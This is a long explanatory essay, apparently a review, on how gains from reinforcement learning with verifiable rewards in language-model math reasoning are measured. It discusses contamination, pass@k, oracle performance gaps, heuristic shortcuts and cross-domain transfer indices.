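| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama3.1-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
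| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Given the same partial problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6 per cent of MATH-500 correctly and Llama answered 2.4 per cent. The end of a question is sometimes easy to guess, so completing it does not by itself prove that a model has memorised it. Even Llama completed 17.8 per cent of MATH-500 when given 80 per cent of the text. But guessing cannot explain why Qwen did much better than Llama on old problems and no better on new ones.

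Memorising a benchmark does not show that memory caused the gain from random rewards. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems, which they called RandomCalculation. Each is a random expression built from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes, and takes between 1 and 20 steps to work out. The answers often have many decimal places, so an all-or-nothing reward would almost never have paid out. They used a graded one instead:

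reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(error, 1) − 0.5 × min(error ÷ size of the correct answer, 1)

If the correct answer is 200 and the model outputs 210, the error is 10. The first penalty reaches its maximum of 0.5, the second is 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, and the reward is 0.475.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B separately on five-step and ten-step problems, using 700 of each and keeping 300 for validation. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and ended above the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave at most small, unstable gains, which faded as the problems grew from five steps to ten. Rewarding inaccurate answers made performance collapse.

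Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination is the main cause of the gains from random and wrong rewards. Their experiment doesn't quite establish this, because long arithmetic differs from competition mathematics in other ways besides being new. Shao and colleagues' results on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams give a better comparison, because both years' exams are of the same type. On the 2024 exams, which Qwen had partly memorised, random and wrong rewards each added 10.2 points. On the 2025 exams, written after the models' training data ended, rewarding anything other than correct answers changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage. These figures are rough, because each year has only 30 questions, worth 3.3 points each, but they agree with the arithmetic results.

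Other evidence suggests that memorisation does not explain the whole gain. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when the numbers in familiar problems were changed, which it could not have done by recalling memorised answers. The model may have memorised methods as well as answers, and clipping would strengthen both. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the network, which it describes as switching the model from reasoning to memorised shortcuts. But the paper counts every problem that went from wrong to right during training as leaked, so it cannot independently show how much of the gain came from leaked problems.

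### Sampling budgets and unanswered questions

Even on new problems, the way researchers run a test can change the result. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in five. Given five attempts, it will solve the problem at least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 per cent. A paper that allowed the trained model five attempts and the base model one would report a gain of 47 points even if training had changed nothing. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that many published gains suffer from unequal numbers of attempts, from contamination, and from trained models tending to answer questions they would once have declined.

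They retested published models under uniform conditions, averaging 32 single attempts at each problem. The largest change was for Open-RS3-1.5B, a small model that scored 30.9 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with the 46.7 its developers had reported. Other scores stayed close to the published figures, including that of DAPO-Qwen-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model that went from 50.0 to 51.6. In the 14 comparisons, the published score was higher eight times and lower six times, and on average it was 2.2 points higher than the retested score.

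These figures compare two scores for each trained model and leave out the base models, so they show how much test conditions can change a score but not how much of any particular gain was false. Tu and colleagues estimate that chance and sampling settings alone can shift an AIME score by 3 to 5 points, so a gain of that size from a single run is weak evidence that the model improved.

Training with a verifier could teach a model to guess rather than leave questions unanswered. The verifier gives 0 to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so guessing never scores worse than declining. Tu and colleagues looked for this effect on short factual questions. They counted the questions each model left unanswered and compared accuracy on the questions all the models in a group attempted. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. This is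 0 for a model that is right 70 per cent of the time when it is 70 per cent confident.

| Model | Unanswered questions | Accuracy on shared questions (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4 | 0.591 |
| The same size after SFT on reasoning | 76 | 17.5 | 0.640 |
| The same size after reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1 | 0.600 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5 | 0.496 |
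| DeepSeek-R1, trained from V3 with reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6 | 0.317 |

The reasoning versions of Qwen answered almost everything and were no more accurate on the shared questions. If the last Qwen model was overconfident throughout, its confidence averaged about 77 per cent on questions it got right 17 per cent of the time. But nearly all of the drop in unanswered questions had already happened after SFT, in which the model imitates written solutions. DeepSeek-R1 also answered more questions than its predecessor, but it was more accurate and better calibrated. The table is therefore good evidence that reasoning training makes models less likely to decline to answer, but weak evidence that checkable rewards are the cause. Tu and colleagues also say the problem is not unique to RLVR.

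The AIME does not penalise wrong answers, so a model can stop admitting uncertainty without lowering its score. For someone who uses a model's mathematics in their work, knowing when it is unsure may be as useful as several more points of accuracy.

Tu and colleagues propose a minimum standard for anyone reporting a gain. Researchers should give both models the same number of attempts, show how accuracy changes as that number grows, and repeat the test with at least three random seeds. They should report how many questions each model declined, its accuracy on questions that both attempted, and its calibration. They should also check each benchmark for contamination and include at least one that shows no sign of it. If a language model grades the answers, they should vary its instructions and report how much the scores change.

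The standard would catch many of the faults described so far, but would not have caught the gain from random rewards on a model with strong habits. The version of *Spurious Rewards* presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning recommends checking for that by training a copy with random or wrong rewards as a control.

### Typical and maximum performance

If a gain passes all these checks, the model now solves more new problems on its first attempt than it did before, under the same conditions. It may have acquired a new ability, or it may use an existing one more often.

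The psychologist Lee Cronbach, in *Essentials of Psychological Testing*, distinguished tests of maximum performance, which measure the best people can do, from tests of typical performance, which measure what they usually do. For a student who is trying hard, the AIME is a test of maximum performance. A single response from a language model is closer to typical performance, because the model may be able to use a good method but do so only occasionally. Qwen's response to placeholder text is an example.

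To estimate a model's maximum, researchers let it try each problem many times and count the problem as solved if any attempt is correct. The measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Running exactly k attempts gives a noisy estimate, so they usually generate a larger number, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the probability that k attempts picked from the n are all wrong. With 10 attempts of which 2 are correct, pass@1 is 0.2. For pass@5, there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five attempts, and C(8, 5) = 56 of them contain no correct one, so the estimate is 1 − 56/252, or 0.78. The simpler calculation 1 − 0.8⁵ gives 0.67, and on average it comes out too low. Researchers then average the result over all the problems in a benchmark.

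The ranking of two models can reverse as k, the number of attempts, grows. On a benchmark of two problems, for example, the base model might solve each in 10 per cent of its attempts, while the trained model solves one in 90 per cent and never solves the other. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 45 per cent and the base model 10 per cent. With seven, the base model scores 52 per cent and the trained model 50 per cent. With fifty, the base model scores over 99 per cent, while the trained model stays at 50 per cent.

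Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama models with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better when given one or a few attempts at each problem, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, many of them in physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and none of the others.

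They also followed one model during training on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems, and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 (%) | Training problems, pass@256 (%) | Other problems, pass@1 (%) | Other problems, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
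| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

In the first 150 training steps, the model improved almost as much on problems outside its training set as on those in it. After that, its score rose by another 16.4 points on the training problems but only 3.2 on the others. Meanwhile, the share of the other problems that it could solve within 256 attempts fell from 69.1 to 63.9 per cent, a loss of about 43 problems.

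Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, though it stops producing some of them. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) provides further support. It sorted solutions by reasoning pattern and found that training made the more successful patterns more common, while the success rate within each pattern stayed about the same.

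On this account, a higher AIME score reflects a real improvement in the model's typical performance but none in its maximum performance. The improvement is useful in practice, since most users ask a question once and have no answer key to pick the correct response out of 256. But it would be wrong to say that the model can now do mathematics it could not do before.

The evidence that training shrinks the range of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that it fails to expand that range. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, all six trained models scored slightly higher than the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts (96.4 to 97.4 per cent, against 96.2 per cent). Three of the six also scored higher on the held-out Omni-MATH problems. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they suggest that moderate training need not shrink the range,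 and that the clearer losses come with longer training on the same problems.

### Correct answers without correct reasoning

Pass@k can count lucky guesses as successes when the answers are short. Someone who guessed an AIME answer at random 1,024 times would hit the right number with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64 per cent. Models don't guess blindly, but a base model that makes varied mistakes may occasionally reach the right number by chance.

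Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the problems the models solved least often. On AIME 2024, the base model produced at least one sound solution for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model did so for four. They found the same crossing pattern in programming, where lucky guesses rarely pass a full set of tests. So guessing probably doesn't explain the whole result, although six problems are too few to rule out a large effect on AIME.

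Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) checked the reasoning on a much larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. Their measure, CoT-Pass@K, uses the same formula but counts an attempt only if both the answer and the model's written working (its "chain of thought", or CoT) are correct. If only one of the two correct answers in the earlier example had correct working, the estimate for five attempts would drop from 0.78 to 0.50.

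They applied it to DAPO-Qwen-32B and its base model, using another language model to check each solution several times. The base model caught up as attempts increased when only the answers were graded, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, up to 1,024 attempts, when the working had to be correct too. Its lead was larger on the 2025 paper, which the base model cannot have seen. If the checks are right, reinforcement learning did raise maximum performance in the sense that matters for mathematical reasoning, and pass@k didn't show this because it gave the base model credit for unsound solutions.

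Much therefore depends on the checker, a model with 8 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues confirmed some of its judgements by hand on very hard problems, and the trained model stayed ahead even when every repeated check had to agree. But repeated checks cannot correct a consistent bias. The checker was trained on a reasoning model's output, so it might be biased towards long, explicit solutions like those DAPO-Qwen-32B produces. A blind review of both models' solutions by mathematicians would be more convincing.

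The advantage was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC problems, which the base model could already solve with sound reasoning in a few attempts. On Minerva, the trained model showed no improvement. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because it was trained only on math problems with whole-number answers, while Minerva has many physics problems and less restricted answers. If so, choosing problems whose answers are easy to check automatically limited what the model gained.

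They also put into formulas the argument that rewarding answers improves reasoning because sound working succeeds more often. Let p be the share of responses with sound working, α the chance that sound working leads to the right answer, and β the chance that unsound working does. For a large group of responses, the average advantages under GRPO are

sound working: (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ

unsound working: −p(α − β) ÷ σ

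where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. With p = 0.3, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, sound responses get about +1.00 on average and unsound ones about −0.43. Training thus favours sound working as long as α is larger than β.

Training stops favouring sound working when α and β are equal, which can happen on easy problems. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the model answered most of the easier training problems correctly almost every time after 180 steps, but the checker still found flaws in a substantial fraction of those solutions. On such problems, unsound working must have led to the right answer nearly as often as sound working. The share of correct answers with sound working kept rising on average for both easy and hard problems, so some of the improvement may have carried over from problems where mistakes still kept the model from getting the reward.

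### Longer training and the 2026 evidence

Another reply to Yue and colleagues is that the models they tested had not trained for long enough, or on varied enough problems. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, trained a small model for much longer, adding a penalty for drifting from a reference model and periodically resetting the training. Tu and colleagues report that the trained model produced solutions that sampling from the base model did not reach, with the largest gains where the base model had been weakest. When they retested the model on the AIME, its scores were close to the published ones, at 45.6 per cent against 48.1 for 2024 and 33.9 against 33.3 for 2025. Wen and colleagues note, however, that *ProRL* also acknowledged some loss of reasoning capacity as measured by pass@k.

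These findings are compatible with those of Yue and colleagues if training can add solutions to some kinds of problem while removing them from others. The effect also depends on what the training rewards. Tu and colleagues describe a study by He and colleagues that found GRPO tends to reinforce responses that were already probable. In that study, giving extra reward to correct but improbable responses increased the number of theorems a model could prove over many attempts.

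Some kinds of training can take a model beyond the limits of its base model. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained to imitate the solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, and it scored well above its base model however many attempts each was given. Their results come from models with at most 32 billion parameters, many of them trained for only a few hundred steps, so they do not show how far reinforcement learning can take a larger model.

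Research published in 2026 has not settled the dispute. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond what its base model can do, if the training follows a curriculum. Other researchers question the measurements both sides rely on. Chilaka and colleagues, cited by Lyu, state in their paper's title that pass@k "is not a property of a model". They found that part of the gain from reinforcement learning remains when the base and trained models get the same prompt format. If prompts and sampling settings can change the measured maximum, a base model's failure in 1,024 attempts may only show that those settings suited it badly. A claim that training created a new ability would be stronger if the base model had also failed under the prompts and settings that suit it best.

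## When training on the test set gives no advantage

A benchmark usually has a training set that developers may use and a test set that they should not train on. A model trained on the test problems should have an unfair advantage, and the size of that advantage should show how much a score depends on having seen the questions. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this advantage for reinforcement learning and found almost none. They conclude that a good score on unseen problems no longer shows that a model generalises, and that current benchmarks hide the failings of reinforcement learning. The result is fairly solid, but other conclusions fit it just as well.

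### The Oracle Performance Gap

The study used two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with about 3 and 7 billion parameters. For each benchmark, the researchers used GRPO to train one copy on the training set and another, the "oracle", on the test set. Both copies earned rewards for correct final answers, and both then took the test. The Oracle Performance Gap is

gap = (oracle's score − ordinary model's score) ÷ oracle's score

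On GSM8K, for example, the 3B oracle scored 87.98 per cent and the ordinary model scored 87.04 per cent. The gap is 0.94 percentage points, or 1.07 per cent of the oracle's score.

The other benchmarks were MATH, HeadQA (multiple-choice questions from Spanish medical exams) and DeepScaler (about 40,000 mathematics problems, many from contests). The researchers also repeated the comparison with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The last column of the table shows the ordinary model's gain from reinforcement learning divided by the oracle's gain.

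| Benchmark and model | Before training (%) | RL on training set (%) | RL on test set (%) | RL gap (%) | SFT gap (%) | Share of oracle's gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 3B | 62.20 | 64.62 | 64.62 | 0.00 | 22.45 | 100 |
| MATH, 7B | 68.80 | 74.04 | 74.00 | −0.05 | 34.58 | 101 |
| GSM8K, 3B | 83.02 | 87.04 | 87.98 | 1.07 | 4.75 | 81 |
| GSM8K, 7B | 88.40 | 91.72 | 91.87 | 0.16 | 4.66 | 96 |
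| DeepScaler, 3B | 33.38 | 35.22 | 34.95 | −0.77 | 16.50 | 117 |
| DeepScaler, 7B | 35.70 | 42.36 | 42.64 | 0.66 | 36.04 | 96 |
| HeadQA, 3B | 54.96 | 67.24 | 67.57 | 0.49 | 25.00 | 97 |
| HeadQA, 7B | 52.24 | 75.20 | 75.60 | 0.53 | 32.01 | 98 |

The gap is measured as a share of the oracle's whole score, most of which the model could already reach before training, so it understates the difference in gains. On GSM8K, the 3B model gained 4.02 points from ordinary training and 4.96 from training on the test set, so a gap of about 1 per cent of the score is about a fifth of the improvement. On MATH, the 7B model gained practically the same amount from ordinary training (5.24 points) as from training on the test set (5.20). For the 3B model on MATH and DeepScaler, the shares of improvement mean little, because the gains are only about two points and the error margins are about one point either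 way.

Chen and colleagues found similarly small gaps with another training algorithm, with a Llama model and on three more question-answering benchmarks. They also report that the gap stayed low with less training data, which is true of most of their results. But with a tenth of the training set, the 3B model fell 5.7 per cent short of the oracle on GSM8K and 6.8 per cent short on HeadQA. On GSM8K it had learned nothing measurable, scoring 83.02 per cent before training and 82.95 per cent after. So the measure can detect a model that has learned too little, even under reinforcement learning.

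### How much the oracles knew

The contrast with SFT is weaker than it looks. A model that had memorised the test solutions would score close to 100 per cent, yet five of the eight SFT oracles scored below the untrained model, two matched it, and one beat it by a point. On MATH, the 7B oracle scored 64.2 per cent, compared with 68.8 before training. With batches of 512 problems and five passes through the data, GSM8K's 1,319 test problems allow only about 15 updates, which leaves little opportunity to memorise them. The large SFT gaps therefore seem to arise because imitation made both models worse in most cases, but lowered the score of the one trained on test solutions by less.

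The reinforcement learning oracles hadn't memorised the test either. The 7B oracle for MATH still got 26 per cent of its own training problems wrong. It had made five attempts at each problem on each of up to five passes, and received only a mark of right or wrong for each attempt, not the stored answer. If it failed a problem every time, GRPO gave it nothing to learn from.

Giving a model the correct answers to test problems may add little to training on the problems alone. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models on test problems without any answers, rewarding each response that agreed with the majority vote among the model's own responses. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024. In their analysis, this method did nearly as well as training on the test problems with the correct answers, and its gains carried over to other mathematics benchmarks.

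Longer training can open a gap between the gains on training problems and on unseen ones. When Yue and colleagues trained a model on problems from Omni-MATH, the gain on unseen problems was 92 per cent of the gain on training problems after 150 steps, but only 56 per cent after 450. The benchmark was the same throughout, so a gap near zero partly reflects how long the model trained, not just the benchmark.

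### What a small gap might mean

A test can be useful even when the gap is negligible, though Chen and colleagues read such a gap as a sign of redundancy, meaning that the test problems resemble the training problems too closely for the test to separate real generalisation from pattern matching. A child who has learned long division from a workbook should do about as well in the exam as a child who practised on the exam questions, and the exam is still useful. A large gap doesn't guarantee that a test is useful. A test of strangers' telephone numbers would have an enormous gap, because learning some numbers doesn't help with others, but it would measure no skill worth having.

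If training taught the model something about the whole type of problem, we would expect a small gap. An experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, supports this explanation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single problem, copied 128 times to fill each batch. One such problem raised the model's score on MATH-500 from 36.0 to 73.6 per cent, the same score it reached after training on 1,209 problems. Almost every other problem they tried raised the score by about 30 points or more. A question about wind pressure on a sail worked well even though its stored answer, 12.8, was slightly wrong (the cube root it calls for is about 12.7). The model solved the sail question almost every time within 100 steps, but its average test score kept rising for more than a thousand.

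A model can't learn the answers to 500 problems from a single question, so whatever it learned must apply to competition problems generally. If so, it hardly matters whether a developer trains on the training set or the test set. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, a 2026 study, reports a related pattern with leaked problems, in which SFT raised scores only on the leaked benchmarks, while GRPO also raised them on clean counterparts.

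It is still unclear how much the models learned beyond the format of answers. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the gain, whether from training on one problem or many, to fixing that format. The same may be true of HeadQA, a medical quiz whose large gains would otherwise make it the best evidence that training on the test set gives no advantage. Before training, the 7B model scored lower than the 3B model, although a larger model should know more medicine. Perhaps the scoring program often failed to find the 7B model's answers. Lyu's rescoring removed most of the apparent gain on multiple-choice questions for models of this size. If something similar happened here, both copies of the model learned where to put the answer, which any set of questions would have taught them.

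### Three stress tests

To find out what the ordinary test misses, Chen and colleagues varied the problems in three ways. To test difficulty, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort MATH problems into five levels and trained a separate 7B model on each. The five models' average scores ranged only from 78.6 to 80.1 per cent. On Level 5, however, the model trained on that level scored 64.0 per cent, 9.1 points above the average of the others. On Level 1, the model trained on that level led by 2.6 points.

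The researchers take this as evidence that averaging over levels hides a gap that grows with difficulty. But they tested each model at its own level on the problems it had trained on, so its lead combines skill at that level with practice on those questions. A separate test used unseen problems, apparently 40 at each level. On this test, the 7B model trained on Level 5 got 52.5 per cent of Level 5 problems right, one problem more than the untrained model. The 3B model trained on Level 5 rose from 22.5 to 47.5 per cent, a gain of ten problems. The researchers also used this test to pick each model's best checkpoint, which inflates the trained models' scores.

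Training the 3B model on easy problems (Level 1) had, if anything, helped it on hard ones (Level 5), where its score rose from 22.5 to 32.5 per cent. The paper describes the trained model as collapsing on hard problems because it scored far lower on them than on Level 1, where it scored 97.5 per cent. The results suggest that hard training problems help a small model more than easy ones do. Overall, the 3B models trained on the two hardest levels scored 78.5 per cent, and those trained on the two easiest scored 72.0 per cent.

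The distribution test is more informative. The researchers converted 44,785 problems into vectors, with similar texts close together, and trained each model on 2,000 problems from the centre of one cluster. They then sorted the remaining problems into five equal bins by distance from that centre and drew 80 from each.

| Distance from training problems | 3B gain (points) | 7B gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
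| Nearest fifth | +2.25 | +7.25 |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest fifth | −3.75 | −2.50 |

Chen and colleagues emphasise the reversal at the bottom of the table and call the learned behaviour harmful outside the setting where it was learned. In a bin of 80, each problem is worth 1.25 points, so the 7B model lost the equivalent of two problems and the 3B model three. If the trained and untrained models differed on 12 of the 80 problems, with each difference equally likely to go either way, chance alone would typically shift the net result by about 3.5 problems, or 4.3 points, which is more than either model lost.

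The fading of the gain is much better supported, because the gain falls at every step for both models. If distance made no difference, the gains in the five bins would fall in strict order only once in 120 times for either model. Distant problems may also differ in difficulty, and the training set was far narrower than a normal one, so the rate of decline wouldn't carry over to ordinary training. But the decline still matters for interpreting a score. For someone who cares equally about all five bins, the 7B model improved by 3.5 points, the average of the column. A test of problems like those in the nearest bin would show an improvement of 7.25 points, about twice as much. This is score inflation in Koretz's sense, and it occurs on problems the model had never seen.

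For the counterfactual test, Gemini rewrote problems to include a false rule that the model had to apply. In one, subtraction comes before multiplication, so 3 × 0 − 2 is −6 instead of −2. The trained model still multiplied first. The 7B model scored 74.8 per cent on standard problems and 41.2 per cent on the rewritten ones, and the 3B model scored 64.2 and 36.0 per cent. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the rewritten problems and judged about 95 per cent of them solvable.

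Chen and colleagues call this definitive evidence that the model recites knowledge instead of reasoning. The test shows that these models often ignore an unfamiliar rule. But the researchers give no score for the untrained models, which may have done just as badly, so the test doesn't show what effect reinforcement learning had.

*Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on a different counterfactual test, part of KOR-Bench, before and after models were trained on logic puzzles with rewards for correct answers. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 17.2 to 79.6 per cent, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 86.4 to 88.8. Qwen's low starting score suggests that part of its rise came from learning to answer in the expected way, though rewarding format alone took it only to 21.6. So training with checkable rewards doesn't always make a model worse at following strange rules. But training on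 logic puzzles may encourage attention to stated rules in a way that training on MATH doesn't, so the effect of mathematics training is still unknown.

### Telling a heuristic from a method

None of these tests shows how a model reached its answers. Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, chose two problems for which a known method gives exactly one best solution, so they could check more than the final number.

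In activity scheduling, the model gets a table of start and finish times and must pick as many non-overlapping activities as possible. The standard method sorts the activities by finishing time, takes the first, then keeps taking the next one that starts after the last one taken has finished. In the longest increasing subsequence problem, the model gets a list of numbers and must find the longest rising sequence that can be made by skipping numbers without reordering them. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606, the solution is 335, 452, 606. In both tasks, the model reports the items it chose and how many there are.

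The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, at first rewarding only the correct count. They tested it on lists of lengths absent from training, sampling 256 responses to each problem and taking the most common one.

On scheduling, the share of correct counts rose from about 24 to 68 per cent. The share of correct schedules also rose, from 0.4 to 34 per cent, although the reward didn't depend on them, so improvement clearly spread from the checked part of the task to an unchecked part. It didn't spread on the subsequence problem, where the model soon stopped writing out any working and gave bare answers. About 58 per cent of its counts were correct, but only about 8 per cent of its sequences were.

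Alam and Rastogi conclude that on this task the model had learned heuristics, rules of thumb that often give the right number without solving the problem. The count is always small for lists of 5 to 16 numbers, so a guess based on the list's length and general upward trend will often be right. The mismatch between counts and sequences is good evidence for this, but not quite proof. Some correct methods find the length of the longest subsequence without recording which numbers are in it, and training did not reward the model for reporting the sequence correctly. However, the missing working makes it less likely that the model did a full calculation.

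For scheduling, the researchers checked whether the models sorted the activities first. Models trained with rewards for the exact schedule often began with a list that they described as sorted, and the schedule they gave most often was correct for over 70 per cent of problems. But the sorted list was entirely correct only about 2 per cent of the time, so the models can't have been using it to choose activities in the way the method requires. They may still have followed part of the method, since a model can pick the right three or four activities from a list with mistakes elsewhere. When the researchers rewarded only correct sorting, the model began to submit the sorted list as its schedule, and the accuracy of its schedules fell to nearly zero.

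Alam and Rastogi also used a statistical model to predict the language model's count from features of the list, such as its length, the share of rising steps and the results of simple shortcuts. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 when predictions are perfect and 0 when they are no better than always guessing the average. R² was −0.002 for the untrained model and between 0.74 and 0.87 for the trained ones, which they interpret as a sign that the trained models use heuristics.

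This inference doesn't work without a control. The true answer also depends on those features, so even a perfect solver's counts would be predictable from them. The researchers don't report how well the features predict the true answers. The model rewarded for getting the sequence right from the start found the correct sequence five times as often as the model rewarded only for counts, yet its R² was higher (0.84 versus 0.74). If a high R² meant reliance on heuristics, the better solver's R² should have been lower.

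A more decisive test would use lists on which the shortcut and the method give different answers. One shortcut is to count each number that is larger than all the numbers before it. For 335, 452, 606 this gives 3, which is correct. For 9, 1, 2, 3, 4 it gives 1, but the correct answer is 4. A model that had learned the method would do well on both kinds of list.

### What unseen problems of the same type can settle

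Scores on lists drawn at random from the same generator, seen or unseen, can't show whether a model has learned the method or a shortcut. A model that has learned the method but makes mistakes on a tenth of all lists would score 90 per cent on both the training lists and new ones. So would a model that has learned a shortcut that fails on a tenth of all lists. The Oracle Performance Gap would be zero for both models.

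In Kane's terms, a held-out test supports generalisation to another test of the same type. It gives very little support for extrapolation to the rest of the construct, because whatever the item type leaves out is missing from both the training set and the test set. It also doesn't show how the model gets its answers. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes problems that models answer correctly through flawed reasoning, and that reasoning barely improves during training.

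Comparing a model's gains on its training problems and on unseen ones is more useful when the gains differ. If the model improves much more on the training problems, as in the later stages of Yue and colleagues' run, this comparison alone shows that the gain on them overstates what the model learned, even about that type of problem. If the gains match, the model may have learned mathematics, a shortcut or an answer format, and telling these apart requires problems on which they would lead to different scores.

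## Training on one subject and testing on others

If training on mathematics makes a model better at reasoning, the model should also improve at programming, planning and science questions, even if it has practised none of them. A shortcut learned from contest questions may work on unseen questions of the same type, but it is unlikely to work on a coding problem, so testing on another subject helps rule it out. However, scores in another subject can also rise because training changed the format of the model's answers.

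### An audit and a controlled experiment

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared over 20 open reasoning models on twelve benchmarks. Four test mathematics, four test other kinds of reasoning, and four need little reasoning. To summarise how far gains in mathematics spread, they defined a Transferability Index:

relative gain = (new score − base score) ÷ base score

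index = 100 × average relative gain in the other group ÷ average relative gain in mathematics

An index of 50 means the other group improved half as much as mathematics, relative to where each started. A negative index means the other group got worse while mathematics improved.

Of the 15 models with listed index values, six were trained by reinforcement learning and nine by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). All six reinforcement learning models had a positive index for other reasoning tasks, and five had a positive index for non-reasoning tasks. Eight of the nine SFT models had a positive index for other reasoning tasks, but all nine had a negative index for non-reasoning tasks.

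These models also differ in size, data and starting point, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, on 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with GRPO, using rewards for correct answers. They trained another with SFT on solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, in its "thinking" mode, which produces long working before the answer. They kept only solutions with correct answers.

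| Group | Benchmark | Base (%) | After RL (%) | After SFT (%) | RL gain (points) | RL relative gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | AIME 2024 | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | +42.7 | +328 |
| Maths | AIME 2025 | 9.3 | 38.0 | 37.0 | +28.7 | +309 |
| Maths | MATH-500 | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 | +27.4 | +45 |
| Maths | OlympiadBench | 27.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | +5.9 | +21 |
| Other reasoning | GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | +15.1 | +35 |
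| Other reasoning | LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | +10.9 | +37 |
| Other reasoning | ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | +54.7 | +511 |
| Other reasoning | HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 | +2.6 | +7 |
| Non-reasoning | CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 | +18.2 | +182 |
| Non-reasoning | MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 | +6.3 | +9 |
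| Non-reasoning | IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | +0.8 | +1 |
| Non-reasoning | HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 | +5.0 | +14 |

Reinforcement learning raised all twelve scores. SFT did almost as well on the AIME but lowered the programming score and all four non-reasoning scores. Huan and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning on mathematics generalises well to other domains, while SFT often makes models forget general abilities. All twelve benchmarks have answers that a program can grade, so they leave out open-ended conversation. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) finds that gains from a verifier level off in that setting.

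### What the index depends on

The index gives a lot of weight to benchmarks on which the base model scored close to zero. A gain of 54.7 points on ACPBench counts as a 511 per cent improvement because the model started at 10.7. Recalculating the index from the scores shows how much it depends on ACPBench and CoQA.

| Benchmarks included | RL index | SFT index | RL average gain (points) | SFT average gain (points) |
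|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other reasoning, all four | 83.9 | 85.7 | +20.8 | +15.2 |
| Other reasoning without ACPBench | 15.0 | −0.5 | +9.5 | +0.9 |
| Non-reasoning, all four | 29.3 | −41.2 | +7.6 | −24.5 |
| Non-reasoning without CoQA | 4.6 | −37.4 | +4.0 | −29.9 |

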